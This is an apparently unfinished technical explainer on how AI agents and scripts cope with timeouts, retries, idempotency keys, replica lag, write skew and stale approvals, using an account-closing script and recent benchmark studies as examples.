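*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tracks every state the service could be in, given the evidence so far. It blocks any action that would add a new violation, such as a duplicate, in at least one of those states. It certifies a task as complete only if the task is complete in all of them. In one test case, the required effect had occurred but no query could confirm it, so the system left the task unresolved.

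Zhu and colleagues tested how two small open models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, act when a call gives no clear answer. When the models saw only the evidence, they reached certified completion in 9 of 58 runs, and the system blocked 317 of their 399 proposed actions as unsafe. When a planning program also suggested the next step, they completed 30 of 58 runs.

Handling a call that gives no clear answer may not require a language model. In a separate experiment without language models, simple fixed rules completed 28 of 37 cases, as many as the planner. The rules took 0.14 seconds of computing time in total, and the planner took 9.5 seconds. But both had a full list of the ways each service might respond, including possible delays and the results of later attempts. A company using a commercial payment service would not normally have such a list.

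### How wording changes an agent's decision

A retry can turn out well by luck even when the evidence didn't justify it, so *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) scores the justification and the outcome separately. A model makes one decision after a timeout and an empty read-back. The benchmark then plays out that decision in three versions of events, in which the first request failed, is still running, or succeeded but isn't visible yet. A retry without an idempotency key works in the first version and creates a duplicate in the other two.

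In one experiment, the prompt included the model's original key, a statement that reusing it was safe, and a second, invalid key. When the invalid key was labeled "Alternative key string", GPT-5.6 Luna reused the original key in 39 of 40 decisions. When the label was "Candidate recovery key", it reused the original key in only 10, used the invalid one in 11 and left the other 19 cases unresolved. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, chose correctly every time. An agent could find an invalid key like this in a log or an old example.

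The order of the options also affected how often the models retried. In a second experiment, no key was available and the prompt gave little information about how reliable the read-back was. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 retried in 84% of decisions, but their retry rates were 17 to 27 percentage points lower when "retry" was listed first.

A single decision doesn't show what an agent will do over a whole task. In a supporting test of single decisions, GPT-5.6 Sol left all 128 cases unresolved and so created no duplicates. In LIMBO, where it could make up to 40 tool calls, the same model created duplicates in 65% of late-commit episodes. The tasks and settings differed, but an agent that doesn't resend a request at first may still do so a few steps later.

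Retinraj found that the wording of instructions can also make agents give up too early. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna had to complete tasks such as sending exactly one invoice after the first attempt had timed out. When that attempt had never run, the models recovered correctly in only 39 of 576 runs and left the work undone in the rest. After Retinraj clarified the instructions, they succeeded in all 576.

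The models had apparently taken "exactly one" as a limit on attempts. The clarification said that it referred to the final effect, and it also gave a procedure:

1. Check the status of the original request.
2. If it is still pending, check again.
3. If it never ran, resend it with the same details and the same key.
4. If it succeeded, stop.

Retinraj then tested the two parts separately. The models recovered in 10 of 288 runs with neither part, in 276 with only the definition, and in 288 with only the procedure. LIMBO's instruction to act exactly once didn't have this paralysing effect, so small differences in phrasing may matter a lot.

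Where an error message appears in the conversation may also affect how well an agent recovers. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) tests this by moving the same message elsewhere, for example into a new user turn. Moving it improved recovery on one benchmark and had no measurable effect on another.

The five main studies agree that an empty read-back doesn't prove that a request failed, and that reusing a key is safe only if the service enforces it. They differ in what they test and leave out:

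| Study | What it tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Li | Whole tasks with many kinds of fault | How often the faults occur in real services |
| Mansoor and colleagues | A wrapper around one model | Late commits, double deliveries and stronger models |
| Zhu and colleagues | A planner that knows how each service may behave | Services whose behaviour is unknown |
| Liu and colleagues | One decision after a timeout | What the agent does next |
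| Retinraj | Task wording and malicious error messages | Long delays and partly completed batches |

### Putting retry logic in the approved program

If the account-closing script has no code for a timeout, it stops and the agent that started it decides what to do. That decision may depend on how someone phrased the task, and the reviewer has no chance to approve it. Retry logic therefore belongs in the program itself, where a reviewer can read the rule and a tester can simulate a timeout to see what happens. For the refund, it could look like this:

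```
async function refundOnce(c, amount) {
  const key = `dormant-2026-12-refund-${c.id}`;
  for (let attempt = 1; attempt <= 5; attempt++) {
    try {
      return await payments.refund(
        { account: c.paymentId, amount },
        { idempotencyKey: key }
      );
    } catch (e) {
      if (e.type !== "timeout") throw e;
      await sleep(30000);
    }
  }
  throw new Error(`Refund outcome unknown for customer ${c.id}`);
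}
```

The function tries up to five times with the same key and amount. If it never gets an answer, the script stops before it deletes the customer, and the error message identifies the refund for a person to look up. The rest of the script still has to check whether the service declined the refund.

If the service ignored the key, this loop could pay a customer five times. A reviewer can't approve it from the text alone, because the right response to a timeout depends on what the service guarantees:

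| What the service guarantees | What the program can do after a timeout |
|---|---|
| It carries out each key at most once, even if the first request is still pending | Resend with the same key |
| Its status query reliably shows whether a request is pending, finished or permanently failed | Keep checking, and resend only after a permanent failure |
| No request takes effect after a stated time | Wait that long, plus any delay in the query, then check |
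| None of these | Stop and ask a person |

The last rule would be excessive for the farewell email. A missing or repeated email does little harm, so the program could record the timeout and move on to the next customer.

Labelling a tool idempotent doesn't provide any of these guarantees. Li (2026), in *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools*, tested a widely available MCP tool for writing files that its author had labelled idempotent. The tool empties the file and then writes the new text. Li paused a call to write "AO" after it had emptied the file but before it wrote the text. A retry of that call succeeded, and a later call replaced the text with "B-EXPANDED". When the paused call resumed, it overwrote the first two characters and left "AOEXPANDED".

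Li caused the pause deliberately, so the test doesn't show how often this happens. Counting duplicates would not have revealed the problem, since there was only ever one file. A program can prevent the problem by waiting for the original call to finish before it writes anything else. But if the reply never arrives, the program can't tell when it is safe to continue.

A long series of retries may also continue after the caller's permission to act has ended. Marla and Bhatnagar (2026), in *Permission to Retry*, compared several ways of resuming an interrupted action. Rechecking permission before each retry passed 36 of their test cases, and relying on a stable key passed 31. A key prevents a second refund, but the script can still pay a first refund that the company has since decided to withhold.

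## Why the same program can behave differently on each run

A company could run the account-closing script twice on exactly the same customer data, with the same credentials and the same server code, and lose different customers each time. In the expression F_v(s, k, q, w), drift changes s, k or v, whereas these two runs differ only in w: timing, chance and the actions of other clients. If the script makes n remote calls from a starting state s₀, then

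final state = R(s₀, k, v; w₁, …, wₙ)

where R is the effect of the whole run. A program is deterministic if the same inputs always give the same result. Most of the script's own lines are deterministic, but the responses to its calls aren't, and those responses determine which customers the loop reaches, what the later requests contain and where the script stops. Checking the data again just before the run can detect drift, but it can't settle values of w that don't exist yet.

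### Which customers the loop reaches

Large services keep several copies of their data, called replicas, and often a separate index for searches. A change takes time to reach every copy, so a search result depends on which copy is read and when. Stripe's *Search customers* lists the delay as under a minute in normal conditions and up to an hour during outages. On HubSpot, a customer-management service, the user tclark228 ran the same query twice and got different results. A HubSpot employee explained that one contact's update had reached the index between the two queries.

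Services also split long results into pages. Stripe returns 10 customers per page by default and 100 at most. Suppose 400 customers match, and a version of the script reads 100 at a time by position and deletes each page before requesting the next. After it deletes the first 100, the remaining customers move up, so positions 101 to 200 now hold the customers who were originally at 201 to 300. The script deletes those, finds nothing at positions 201 to 300, and stops with 200 customers left. But if the index lags behind the deletions, the positions don't move and the script deletes all 400. Stripe's *Search* warns that even without deletions, records can occasionally change order between pages, so some go missing or appear twice.

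Clocks and random numbers affect the list too. A script that computes "two years ago today" selects different customers just before and just after midnight, and when midnight falls depends on the time zone setting. A script that closes a random tenth of the accounts as a trial picks a different tenth on each run unless it reuses a saved list.

### A customer who has just come back

Customer 4417 last ordered in June 2023 and has a balance of $50. The replica that handles searches is 40 seconds behind the main database.

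| Time | Event | Last order in main database | Last order in replica |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | The customer places a new order | Today | June 2023 |
| 09:00:20 | The script searches, and the replica returns customer 4417 | Today | June 2023 |
| 09:00:21 | The script refunds $50 | Today | June 2023 |
| 09:00:22 | The script deletes the customer | No record | June 2023 |
| 09:00:23 | The script sends the farewell email | No record | June 2023 |
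| 09:00:40 | The new order reaches the replica | No record | Today |

If the main database had handled the search, the customer would have kept the account. The script's logic and the data at 09:00:20 are the same in both cases.

The script could compare each returned record with the cutoff date again. This helps with services that search old data but return current records. For example, a Stripe search for `requires_capture` can return payments marked `succeeded`, because Stripe filters on a cached status. The second comparison would not help customer 4417, whose whole record came from the replica. Reading the record from the main database just before the refund would catch this order, though the customer could still place another one a moment later.

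A HubSpot user, Rna81, described a similar script that searched for stale records and set a "delete flag" on each. The search returned records from outside the requested period, perhaps because of lag or a mistake in the filter. Since the script only flagged records, someone could still correct them.

### Where the script stops

HubSpot's *Search the CRM* limits each account to five search requests per second. All of a company's programs share that limit, so a colleague's sales report could cause HubSpot to refuse a search from the paged version of the script. The script doesn't catch errors, so it would stop at whichever page it had reached.

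A batch request can also fail partway. If the script sent deletions 100 at a time, the service might delete 97 customers and reject the other three because someone else was editing their records. If the service returned an error, the script would stop before sending any of the 100 farewell emails. If it only listed the failures inside an ordinary response, the script would not detect them and would send farewell emails to three people who still had accounts.

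Other clients can interfere with a program even if it checks for their changes. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, three independent copies of a program keep the network address of AWS's DynamoDB database service up to date. On 19 October 2025, one copy checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but was then unusually delayed while a second copy applied a much newer plan. The delayed copy overwrote the newer plan with its old one, which the second copy then deleted as outdated. This removed every address for the service in that region, and engineers had to repair it by hand. The program had the same flaw on ordinary days, but it caused no harm as long as the copies ran quickly.

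During a staged rollout, a service runs old and new versions at the same time, so w also determines which v handles a request. This made Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 hard to diagnose, and its engineers at first suspected an attack. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) explains that the company was gradually changing permissions across a group of database machines. Every five minutes, a program ran the same query on one of them to build a configuration file. Machines with the new permissions returned extra rows, and the oversized file crashed the software that routes web traffic. Traffic recovered when the query next ran on a machine with the old permissions. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* notes that the same test might succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45.

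The file was input for a machine-learning model that scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. Cloudflare was partway through replacing its routing software, and the two versions failed differently. The new version returned errors, while the old one gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked real people. Because the account-closing script is itself a bot, a service that uses such a model could accept the script's requests on one run and refuse them on the next. Services that use a language model can also vary between runs, because these models usually choose words partly at random. A help desk that sorts messages this way might file the same complaint under "billing" on one run and "cancellation" on another.

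### Twenty calls, 3.5 billion sequences

Suppose a plan makes 20 calls, and each can succeed, fail or time out. The number of possible outcome sequences is

3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401

If a program makes 20 API calls and each can succeed, fail or time out, there are about 3.5 billion possible combinations of outcomes. A program that catches every error and carries on can produce all of them. One that stops at the first failure or timeout can produce only 41, because it either completes every call or stops at one of the 20 for one of two reasons. A reviewer could check whether each of the 41 leaves the data in an acceptable state, although the contents of successful responses would still vary.

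If each call succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that all 20 succeed is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

The same calculation gives 30% for the 121 calls that the account-closing script makes for forty customers. For a program to complete 20 calls 99% of the time, each call must succeed about 99.95% of the time.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the calls fail independently, meaning that one call's failure doesn't change the chance that another fails. The plan would succeed 99% of the time if all 20 calls always failed together, and 80% of the time if no two calls ever failed in the same run. The true success rate must be between these two figures.

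In practice, failures often happen together. For almost three hours after DynamoDB lost its addresses, other AWS services that depended on it also failed. A customer database, a payment processor and a mail provider that all ran in that region could have gone down at once. If failures were independent, one retry would raise a call's success rate from 99% to 99.99%, but retrying after 30 seconds does little good during a three-hour outage.

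### Write skew

Databases use transactions to limit interference between programs. The isolation level determines how much transactions can affect one another while they run. At the strictest level, called serializable, the result is always the same as if the transactions had run one after another in some order.

*Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (Ports and Grittner, 2012) shows what can go wrong at a weaker isolation level. A hospital must always have at least one doctor on call. Two programs each check that at least two doctors are on call, then take one off call.

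| Step | First program | Second program | On call afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counts two doctors | | Alice and Bob |
| 2 | | Counts two doctors | Alice and Bob |
| 3 | Takes Alice off call | | Bob |
| 4 | | Takes Bob off call | Nobody |

Under snapshot isolation, each transaction reads the data as it was when the transaction began, and the database detects a conflict only if two transactions change the same row. Two programs that change different rows can therefore both succeed, even if their combined changes break a rule. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* calls this anomaly *write skew* and gives the example of a bank that lets either of two joint accounts go negative as long as their combined balance doesn't. If each account holds $100, two programs could each read a combined balance of $200 and withdraw $150 from a different account, leaving the pair $100 overdrawn.

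A reviewer who read either program alone would be right to approve it, since it never breaks the rule when it runs by itself. To find the problem, a reviewer has to consider the programs together. Twenty programs form 190 pairs, and checking every pair can still miss problems. Ports and Grittner give another example that requires three transactions, one of which only reads data. They developed their method partly for the Wisconsin court system, where more than 20 programmers were constantly writing new queries and nobody could keep such an analysis up to date. A company whose AI systems submit new plans every day would have the same difficulty.

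When PostgreSQL's serializable isolation level detects a possible conflict, it cancels one of the transactions, and the program has to retry it. In Ports and Grittner's tests, the serializable level was less than 7% slower than snapshot isolation. But PostgreSQL uses a weaker level by default, and a transaction in one database can't cover calls to three companies.

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar anomaly with two AI agents working on the same group of servers. One agent had to find and repair every service running a faulty version of its software. The other had to create a trial copy of one of those services. The first agent listed the services before the copy existed, and the second read the version number before the repair. Both reported success, but the copy ran the faulty version. Running the agents one after the other, in either order, would have left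 every service on the correct version.

Lyu and colleagues tested agents on ten sets of tasks, which they chose because the agents' work overlapped. Uncoordinated agents passed only 13% of trials. Their system notifies an agent when another agent changes something the first has read, so that the first can correct its work. The system came within 5% of the success rate of running the agents one at a time and was 1.4 times as fast.

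### Replaying a run from a log

Record-and-replay makes a past run repeatable. The program's own code must be deterministic, so anything that could vary, including remote responses, the time and random numbers, goes through a supervising system that logs each result. If the program crashes, the supervisor restarts it from the first line and supplies the logged results instead of repeating the calls. When the log runs out, the program continues with real calls. Engineers call this durable execution. The open-source system Temporal and the AWS tool for long-running programs described earlier both work this way.

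Suppose the account-closing script crashes after refunding its 23rd customer. The log holds 68 results: one search, three calls for each of the first 22 customers, and the last refund. On replay, the script receives all 68 from the log, and the first call it actually makes is to delete customer 23. The refund amount also stays the same, because the balance comes from the log.

A crash between a refund and its log entry still leaves the outcome unknown, so the refund needs an idempotency key as well. On replay, the program must also request the same calls in the same order. If a developer edits the script before the restart, or a line reads the computer's clock directly, the program may request a deletion where the log holds a refund. The supervisor then has to stop because the logged result doesn't match the request.

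You can't use a log to predict a new run, which will have its own replicas, delays and competing clients. The logged data also goes out of date. If the script crashes on Friday and resumes on Monday, the replay uses Friday's customer list, which still includes anyone who placed an order over the weekend. A fresh search would probably find those orders, but the script could then no longer continue the original run exactly.

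Replay suits a code-based plan better than an agent that decides each step as it goes. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) points out that restarting an agent won't reproduce its reasoning, because a language model generated it. If an agent crashes after weighing several edits to a program but before writing any, its replacement has to start reasoning again. A supervisor could log the model's outputs too, but after the last logged output, the replacement might choose differently from the agent that crashed.

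### How agents cope with unreliable tools

An agent can work around a failure that would stop a fixed script. *ResiliBench* (Ao, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this on 5,040 simulated tasks using 30 APIs. According to its conference poster, the agent had ten conversational turns per task, and the base success rate was 80% per call. At that rate, a program that made five independent calls without retrying would finish 33% of the time. Retrying each failed call once would raise that to 82%.

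The seven models received each task with four different prompts:

| Prompt | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Basic task information | 51.4% |
| The same, with instructions to reason step by step | 50.8% |
| A plan computed to succeed as often as possible despite failures | 62.1% |
| The computed plan with deliberate mistakes | 54.3% |

Giving the models a good plan helped, but instructing them to reason did not. Even a flawed plan did slightly better than none on average, though the models differed widely. The flaws lowered GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 67.7% to 62.2% and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 60.1% to 20.0%. These models are old. Every prompt also faced the same failure rate, so the averages don't show how much harm the failures did.

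In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added tool failures to existing benchmarks to measure the harm they cause. They tested seven models on ten groups of tasks, and performance fell in 69 of the 70 combinations, by up to 46.7 percentage points. The right response was sometimes to retry, sometimes to switch to an equivalent tool, and sometimes to recognise that the task had become impossible.

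*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark with 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools. An agent has to search for tools and combine at least five of them, using the output of one as input to the next. Some tests block tools the agent needs by replacing them with tools that return an error, return a wrong value without warning, or do something related but different. Retrying a blocked tool doesn't help, because it stays blocked, but there is always at least one other way to complete the task.

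Without blocking, Gemini-3.1-Pro completed 77.06% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 completed 51.90%. GPT-5.4 fell to about 30% when only one route remained, and to 11.36% when that route was the longest. Telling agents to keep going after a wrong answer raised most models' scores by less than five points.

Silent failures, where a tool returns a wrong value instead of an error message, did the most damage. In one example, a tool for checking refunds returns `refund_status=tuna`. Across four models, agents passed such values on to later tools in 42.2% of cases, but they never passed on an error message. When agents substituted another tool, at most 3% of the substitutes did something different from the original. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) reports a similar result on another benchmark, where agents failed more because they didn't notice or recover from problems than because they made too few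 calls.

A code-based plan can check for some silent failures before it uses a value. If the account-closing script deletes a customer only when the refund's status is exactly `paid`, a status of `tuna` prevents the deletion. The script would still delete the customer if the service returned `paid` for a refund it had never made.

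## How an approved plan goes stale, and how to tie it to the state that was reviewed

A reviewer who approves the account-closing script at 9 a.m. judges it by the customer data, permissions and company rules at that time. If the script runs at 5 p.m., any of these may have changed. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which a system checks that a condition holds and later acts as if it still does.

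*Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) analyses the classic examples, which involve files. A program with administrator rights checks that a user may read a file, then opens the file by name. Between the two steps, the user replaces the file with a link to a file they may not read, and the program opens the linked file.

For a code-based plan, the review is the check and the run is the use. Several things can change in between:

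| What changes | Example for the account-closing script |
|---|---|
| Data | A customer on the list places an order |
| Permissions | An administrator gives the script's account access to a second region |
| Policy | The company decides to keep all accounts for three years |
| Server code | The database provider changes what a deletion removes |
| Prices | The payment processor raises its fee for refunds |

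A new policy can make a call's effects unacceptable without changing them, so a check of the data alone would miss the policy change.

### The chance that something changes

Suppose a plan uses 200 customer records, each record has a 0.1% chance per hour of changing, and the plan runs eight hours after its approval. The chance that at least one record changes is

1 − 0.999^(200 × 8) = 1 − 0.999^1600 ≈ 0.80

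or about 80%, although any single record has a 99.2% chance of staying the same. On average, 1.6 of the 200 records change. To keep the chance of any change below 5%, the company would have to run the plan within about 15 minutes.

The calculation assumes that records change independently and that the chance of a change is the same every hour. If a single job always updated all 200 records together, and had a 0.1% chance per hour of running, the chance of a change in eight hours would be only 0.8%. Unequal rates make less difference. If 20 busy records each had a 1% chance of changing per hour and the other 180 never changed, the chance of at least one change would still be about 80%, but the company could recheck 20 records instead of 200.

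Real changes tend to cluster. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed 19,099 entries in the official public list of MCP servers for 89 days. On a typical day, 1.47% of the entries changed. Compounded over 30 days, that rate would mean 35.8% of entries had changed, but the measured share was 11.9%, because the same servers kept changing. The most active 5% produced 61% of all changes, and about three-quarters of the entries never changed. A company that estimates drift by counting changes per day will therefore overestimate how many records are out of date after a month.

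### Gaps of a few seconds

AI agents have this problem even when nobody reviews their actions, because a model takes time to generate its next action after reading something. Lilienthal and Hong (2025) introduced TOCTOU-Bench in *Mind the Gap* to measure how common the risk is. They started with the 97 tasks of AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, messaging and office work. They removed tasks designed for a different kind of attack and tasks with fewer than two tool calls, which left 66. In 56 of these, an early call reads something and a later call depends on it not having changed.

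They also tried three defences with the model GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. An automatic detector that judged pairs of tools by their descriptions caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark and 14% of those the agent planned itself. Merging two calls into one tool shortened the gap between them from 1.7 seconds to 0.07. With all three defences, the share of runs containing a vulnerable sequence fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three tasks.

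Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source web-browsing agents on five real websites and nine pages of their own, which changed on a fixed schedule. In one case, the agent had to buy a ticket if it cost at most $600. The page showed $500 while the agent was deciding and $700 by the time it clicked. In other cases, an advertisement slid over the link the agent was about to click, or a one-time password expired.

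All ten agents failed every case that involved changing prices, changing stock or expiry. Three of them coped with the moving advertisements because they select page elements by their identity in the code, whereas the others click at a position on the screen. Selecting by identity didn't help with the ticket, since the "buy" button was still the right button.

Jiang and colleagues found that warning an agent in its instructions that pages can change made no difference. They then added software that watches the page while the agent thinks and cancels the action if anything relevant changes. This prevented every failure in ten runs of each case. Changes can still go unnoticed between the last check and the click, but that gap is about 0.13 seconds, down from roughly ten seconds of thinking time.

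A code-based plan avoids most of this thinking time because the program goes straight from one call to the next. But the review can add minutes or hours between when someone looks at the data and when the program changes it.

### Predicting how long an approval will last

Some approvals stay valid longer than others. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured this in five simulated systems that adjust their own settings, including a network of sensors and a service that assigns jobs to computers. A proposed action is acceptable if it meets a fixed rule. In the sensor network, for example, at most 10% of data packets may be lost. Shraga and colleagues checked an action against the rule when the system proposed it and again several simulator steps later.

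After eight steps, the verdict had changed in 5.3% of cases in the job service and 48.4% in the sensor network, with the other three systems in between. These figures include refusals that would have become approvals. Of the approvals that were correct when given, between 3.4% and 24.7% had become invalid.

Reviewing faster would not always have helped. In the sensor network, nearly half of the verdicts had changed after one step. In a simulated online marketplace, the share rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight, so a faster reviewer would have made fewer outdated decisions there. A step represents a different length of time in each system, so the percentages can't be converted into a rate per hour.

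Shraga and colleagues propose a rule for setting an approval's lifetime. Let z be the measured quantity, such as packet loss, and θ its limit. The margin is the distance to the limit,

m = θ − z

and the volatility is a running average of recent movements, updated at each step t:

vₜ = 0.1 |zₜ − zₜ₋₁| + 0.9 vₜ₋₁

The approval lasts for m / v steps, up to a fixed maximum, where m is the distance between the current value and the limit, and v is the recent average movement per step. If packet loss is 6%, the limit is 10% and the recent average movement is one percentage point per step, the approval lasts four steps, so an action that would take effect after eight steps needs a new check. With this rule, the share of approvals that had become invalid after eight steps fell to between 0% and 1.8%.

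The rule can fail because v is an average of past movements, and a sudden jump can exceed it. If packet loss rises by five points in the first step, the approval becomes invalid with three steps left to run. The rule would be a guarantee if v were the largest possible movement in one step, because packet loss could then rise by at most four points in four steps and would stay within the limit.

The account-closing script depends mostly on facts that change abruptly. The date of a customer's last order may stay in June 2023 for years, then change to today's date when they buy something. The margin rule would give approval to close that account the longest lifetime it allows, until a new order invalidated the approval.

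### Changes over weeks and months

A company may also approve a program once and run it every month, which leaves more time for the services it calls to change. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested the online APIs in ToolBench, a benchmark released the year before, and found that only 44.4% of calls succeeded. Most of the rest failed because the API was unavailable, and some because the caller lacked authorisation. A language model wrote the test calls, so errors in those calls may have caused some of the failures.

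Newer measurements also show rapid change. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, tested remotely hosted MCP servers every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. They also compared old and new versions of 515 servers with published code. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn 22.1%. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 193 of 464 MCP servers found by scanning the internet were unreachable three days later. Many of these were probably temporary servers started for a single job, so a paid business service should last much longer.

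A missing server causes an error, but a change in a tool's responses is harder to notice. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sent the same test requests to 59 tools on 16 real MCP servers eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses even though the testers had pinned the tools' versions. A pinned tool can still depend on a hosted service, as the email tool described earlier does.

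ProbeID uses these test requests as a safeguard. At approval, a client stores a tool's responses to a set of requests. Before the tool's next use, the client repeats some of the requests and stops if the responses differ too much from the stored ones. In a test of 16 tasks in which a changed tool could corrupt an agent's data, this reduced the number of corrupted tasks from 15 to 9. It missed changes that none of the stored requests triggered, and it can't detect an effect that leaves the response the same. It also works better for tools that read data than for tools that change it, because repeated test deletions would need a separate copy of the database.

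### Version numbers and conditional writes

Rechecking more often shortens the gap between check and use, but a conditional write can close it. The service itself makes the comparison, in four steps:

1. The service gives each record a version number and raises it whenever the record changes.
2. During the review, trusted software reads the record and stores its version, say 17, with the approval.
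3. The program asks the service to make a change only if the version is still 17.
4. The service compares the versions and makes the change in one indivisible step. If the version is now 18, it refuses and changes nothing.

Engineers call the fourth step compare-and-swap. In a database, it can be a single command:

```
DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 4417 AND version = 17;
```

Web services can do the same through HTTP. The service sends each record with an `ETag` header that labels the record's current version. To change the record, a client sends the label back in an `If-Match` header. If the label no longer matches, the service returns status code 412, "Precondition Failed".

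The comparison has to happen in the same step as the change. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, using a PostgreSQL database and 16 kinds of operation, such as restarting a job or deleting a file. One program read and checked the record, then wrote the change as a separate step. When the experimenters altered the database between the check and the write, this program made an unsafe change in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as a program with no check. Conditional writes, which check the record and change it in one step, made no unsafe changes in 3,520 trials.

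In that experiment, changes were far more likely than usual to land in the gap between the check and the write. When other programs made changes at random times, the separate check let through unsafe changes in at most 0.2% of attempts. If a service doesn't support conditional writes, checking immediately before a write is therefore much better than not checking, though it offers little protection against someone who can time their change.

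*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) reports a simpler test of compare-and-swap. In 200 runs, another program changed the data first, and the system refused all 200 writes. In another 200 runs, the write came first, and all 200 writes succeeded.

When a plan depends on several records, the service can check all of their versions before it changes any of them. *S-Bus* (2026), a system for agents that share data, takes a lock so that nothing else can write, then compares the version of every record the agent has read, as well as the one it wants to change. This prevents problems like the two doctors both going off call, but only if all the records are in the same system.

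### A conflict on the delete line

If the customer database supports version conditions, the delete line could read:

```
await crm.deleteCustomer({ id: c.id }, { ifMatch: c.version });
```

In the original script, `c` comes from a search at the start of the run. Checking the version from that search would catch changes made between the search and the deletion, but would miss any made between the review and the run. To catch those too, the script has to use a saved list of the customers and versions that the reviewer saw.

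Suppose customer 4417 is on the approved list at version 17, and that a new order raises the version.

| Time | Event | Version in the database |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The reviewer approves the list | 17 |
| 13:20 | The customer places an order | 18 |
| 17:00:00 | The script refunds $50 | 18 |
| 17:00:01 | The script requests the deletion, on condition that the version is 17 | 18 |
| 17:00:01 | The database refuses and returns an error | 18 |

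The customer keeps the account, but has received a refund that the company didn't intend to pay. The script also stops at the error, so everyone further down the list has to wait. A better version would check the condition before it pays anything:

```
const claimed = await crm.updateCustomer(
  { id: c.id, status: "closing" },
  { ifMatch: c.version }
);
```

For customer 4417, this call fails and no money moves. A script that catches this error can add the customer to a list for a new review and go on to the next customer. If the call succeeds, the script pays the refund and then deletes the record only if its version still matches the one in `claimed`. The customer could still place an order between the refund and the deletion unless the database blocks new orders on accounts marked "closing". The company also has to check whether a refund updates the balance in the customer record. If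 it does, the script's own refund raises the version and the database rejects every deletion.

Version conditions also help with requests that take effect late. If a deletion times out and the script resends it, both requests carry the same version, so the database can execute at most one.

As with idempotency keys, the condition works only if the service enforces it. A developer can check this in a test environment by sending a delete request with the wrong version. If the service ignores `If-Match`, it will delete the record anyway.

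The version number should also never pass through the language model. Zheng and colleagues compared version numbers stored by the software with those that models copied into their requests. Phi-4-mini, a small model, wrote the wrong number in 43.7% of its requests. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the record's new version, so the database accepted a change it should have refused. This happened in 14.7% of Phi-4-mini's decisions, and never when the software supplied the number.

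The wording of the refusal matters if an agent will handle it. When Zheng and colleagues told four small models only that the version had changed and showed them a possibly outdated copy of the record, the models tried the unsafe action again in 48.2% of cases. When the message included the failed condition and the current value, they did so in 1.6%.

### Terraform's saved plans

Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud infrastructure such as servers, applies the same idea to a whole plan. Engineers describe the infrastructure they want in text files, and Terraform works out how that differs from its state file, a record of what it has already created.

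An engineer can save the result as a plan file that lists every resource Terraform will create, change or destroy, and a colleague then reviews the list. When someone applies the saved file, Terraform carries out those actions without making a new plan, so editing the text files after the review has no effect. Before it starts, Terraform compares the serial number of the current state file with the one in the plan. If another operation has updated the state file since the plan was made, Terraform stops and reports that the saved plan is stale.

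This ties the approval to a specific list of actions and a specific starting point, whereas approval of the account-closing script covers whatever its search returns. But the serial number changes only when the state file does. If a colleague resizes a server through the cloud provider's website, the state file stays the same and the plan passes the check. The check can also reject a plan unnecessarily. If two servers are in the same state file, a change to one makes a saved plan for the other stale.

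### Quotes, holds and approvals that expire

A version condition detects a change and refuses to act. A quote or a hold instead prevents the change for a limited time.

A seller's quote includes a price, an identifier and an expiry time. The buyer's program includes the identifier in its order, and the seller either charges the quoted price or refuses because the quote has expired. A reviewer who approves a purchase at $500 then knows that it can't cost $700. The seller bears the risk of price changes until the quote expires, so quotes for volatile prices tend to expire quickly. If the seller doesn't offer quotes, a maximum price in the order can serve the same purpose if the seller enforces it.

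A hold reserves something, such as a hotel room, an airline seat or money on a customer's card, so that nobody else can take it until the hold ends. This is more reliable than a condition, but an abandoned plan can stop others from booking an empty room until the hold expires.

Approvals can work in a similar way. Shraga and colleagues suggest that each approval should record the action, the data behind the decision, the time of that data, a rule for when the approval expires or needs a recheck, and what to do if it has expired. If an approval has expired, the account-closing script could skip that customer and ask for a new review.

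Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, give the example of an AI agent that may approve insurance claims below $5,000 without a senior reviewer. It approves one for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. Their system stores every fact that the approval depended on, so the new estimate cancels the approval and the claim goes to a senior reviewer. A change to an unrelated fact leaves the approval in place. In a scripted test with 42 cases, 15 approvals later became invalid. The system stopped 14 of the actions in time and had to offset the effects of the fifteenth. The comparison system never rechecked anything, so the test doesn't show that this method is better than a simple check just before payment.

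### When someone withdraws the approval

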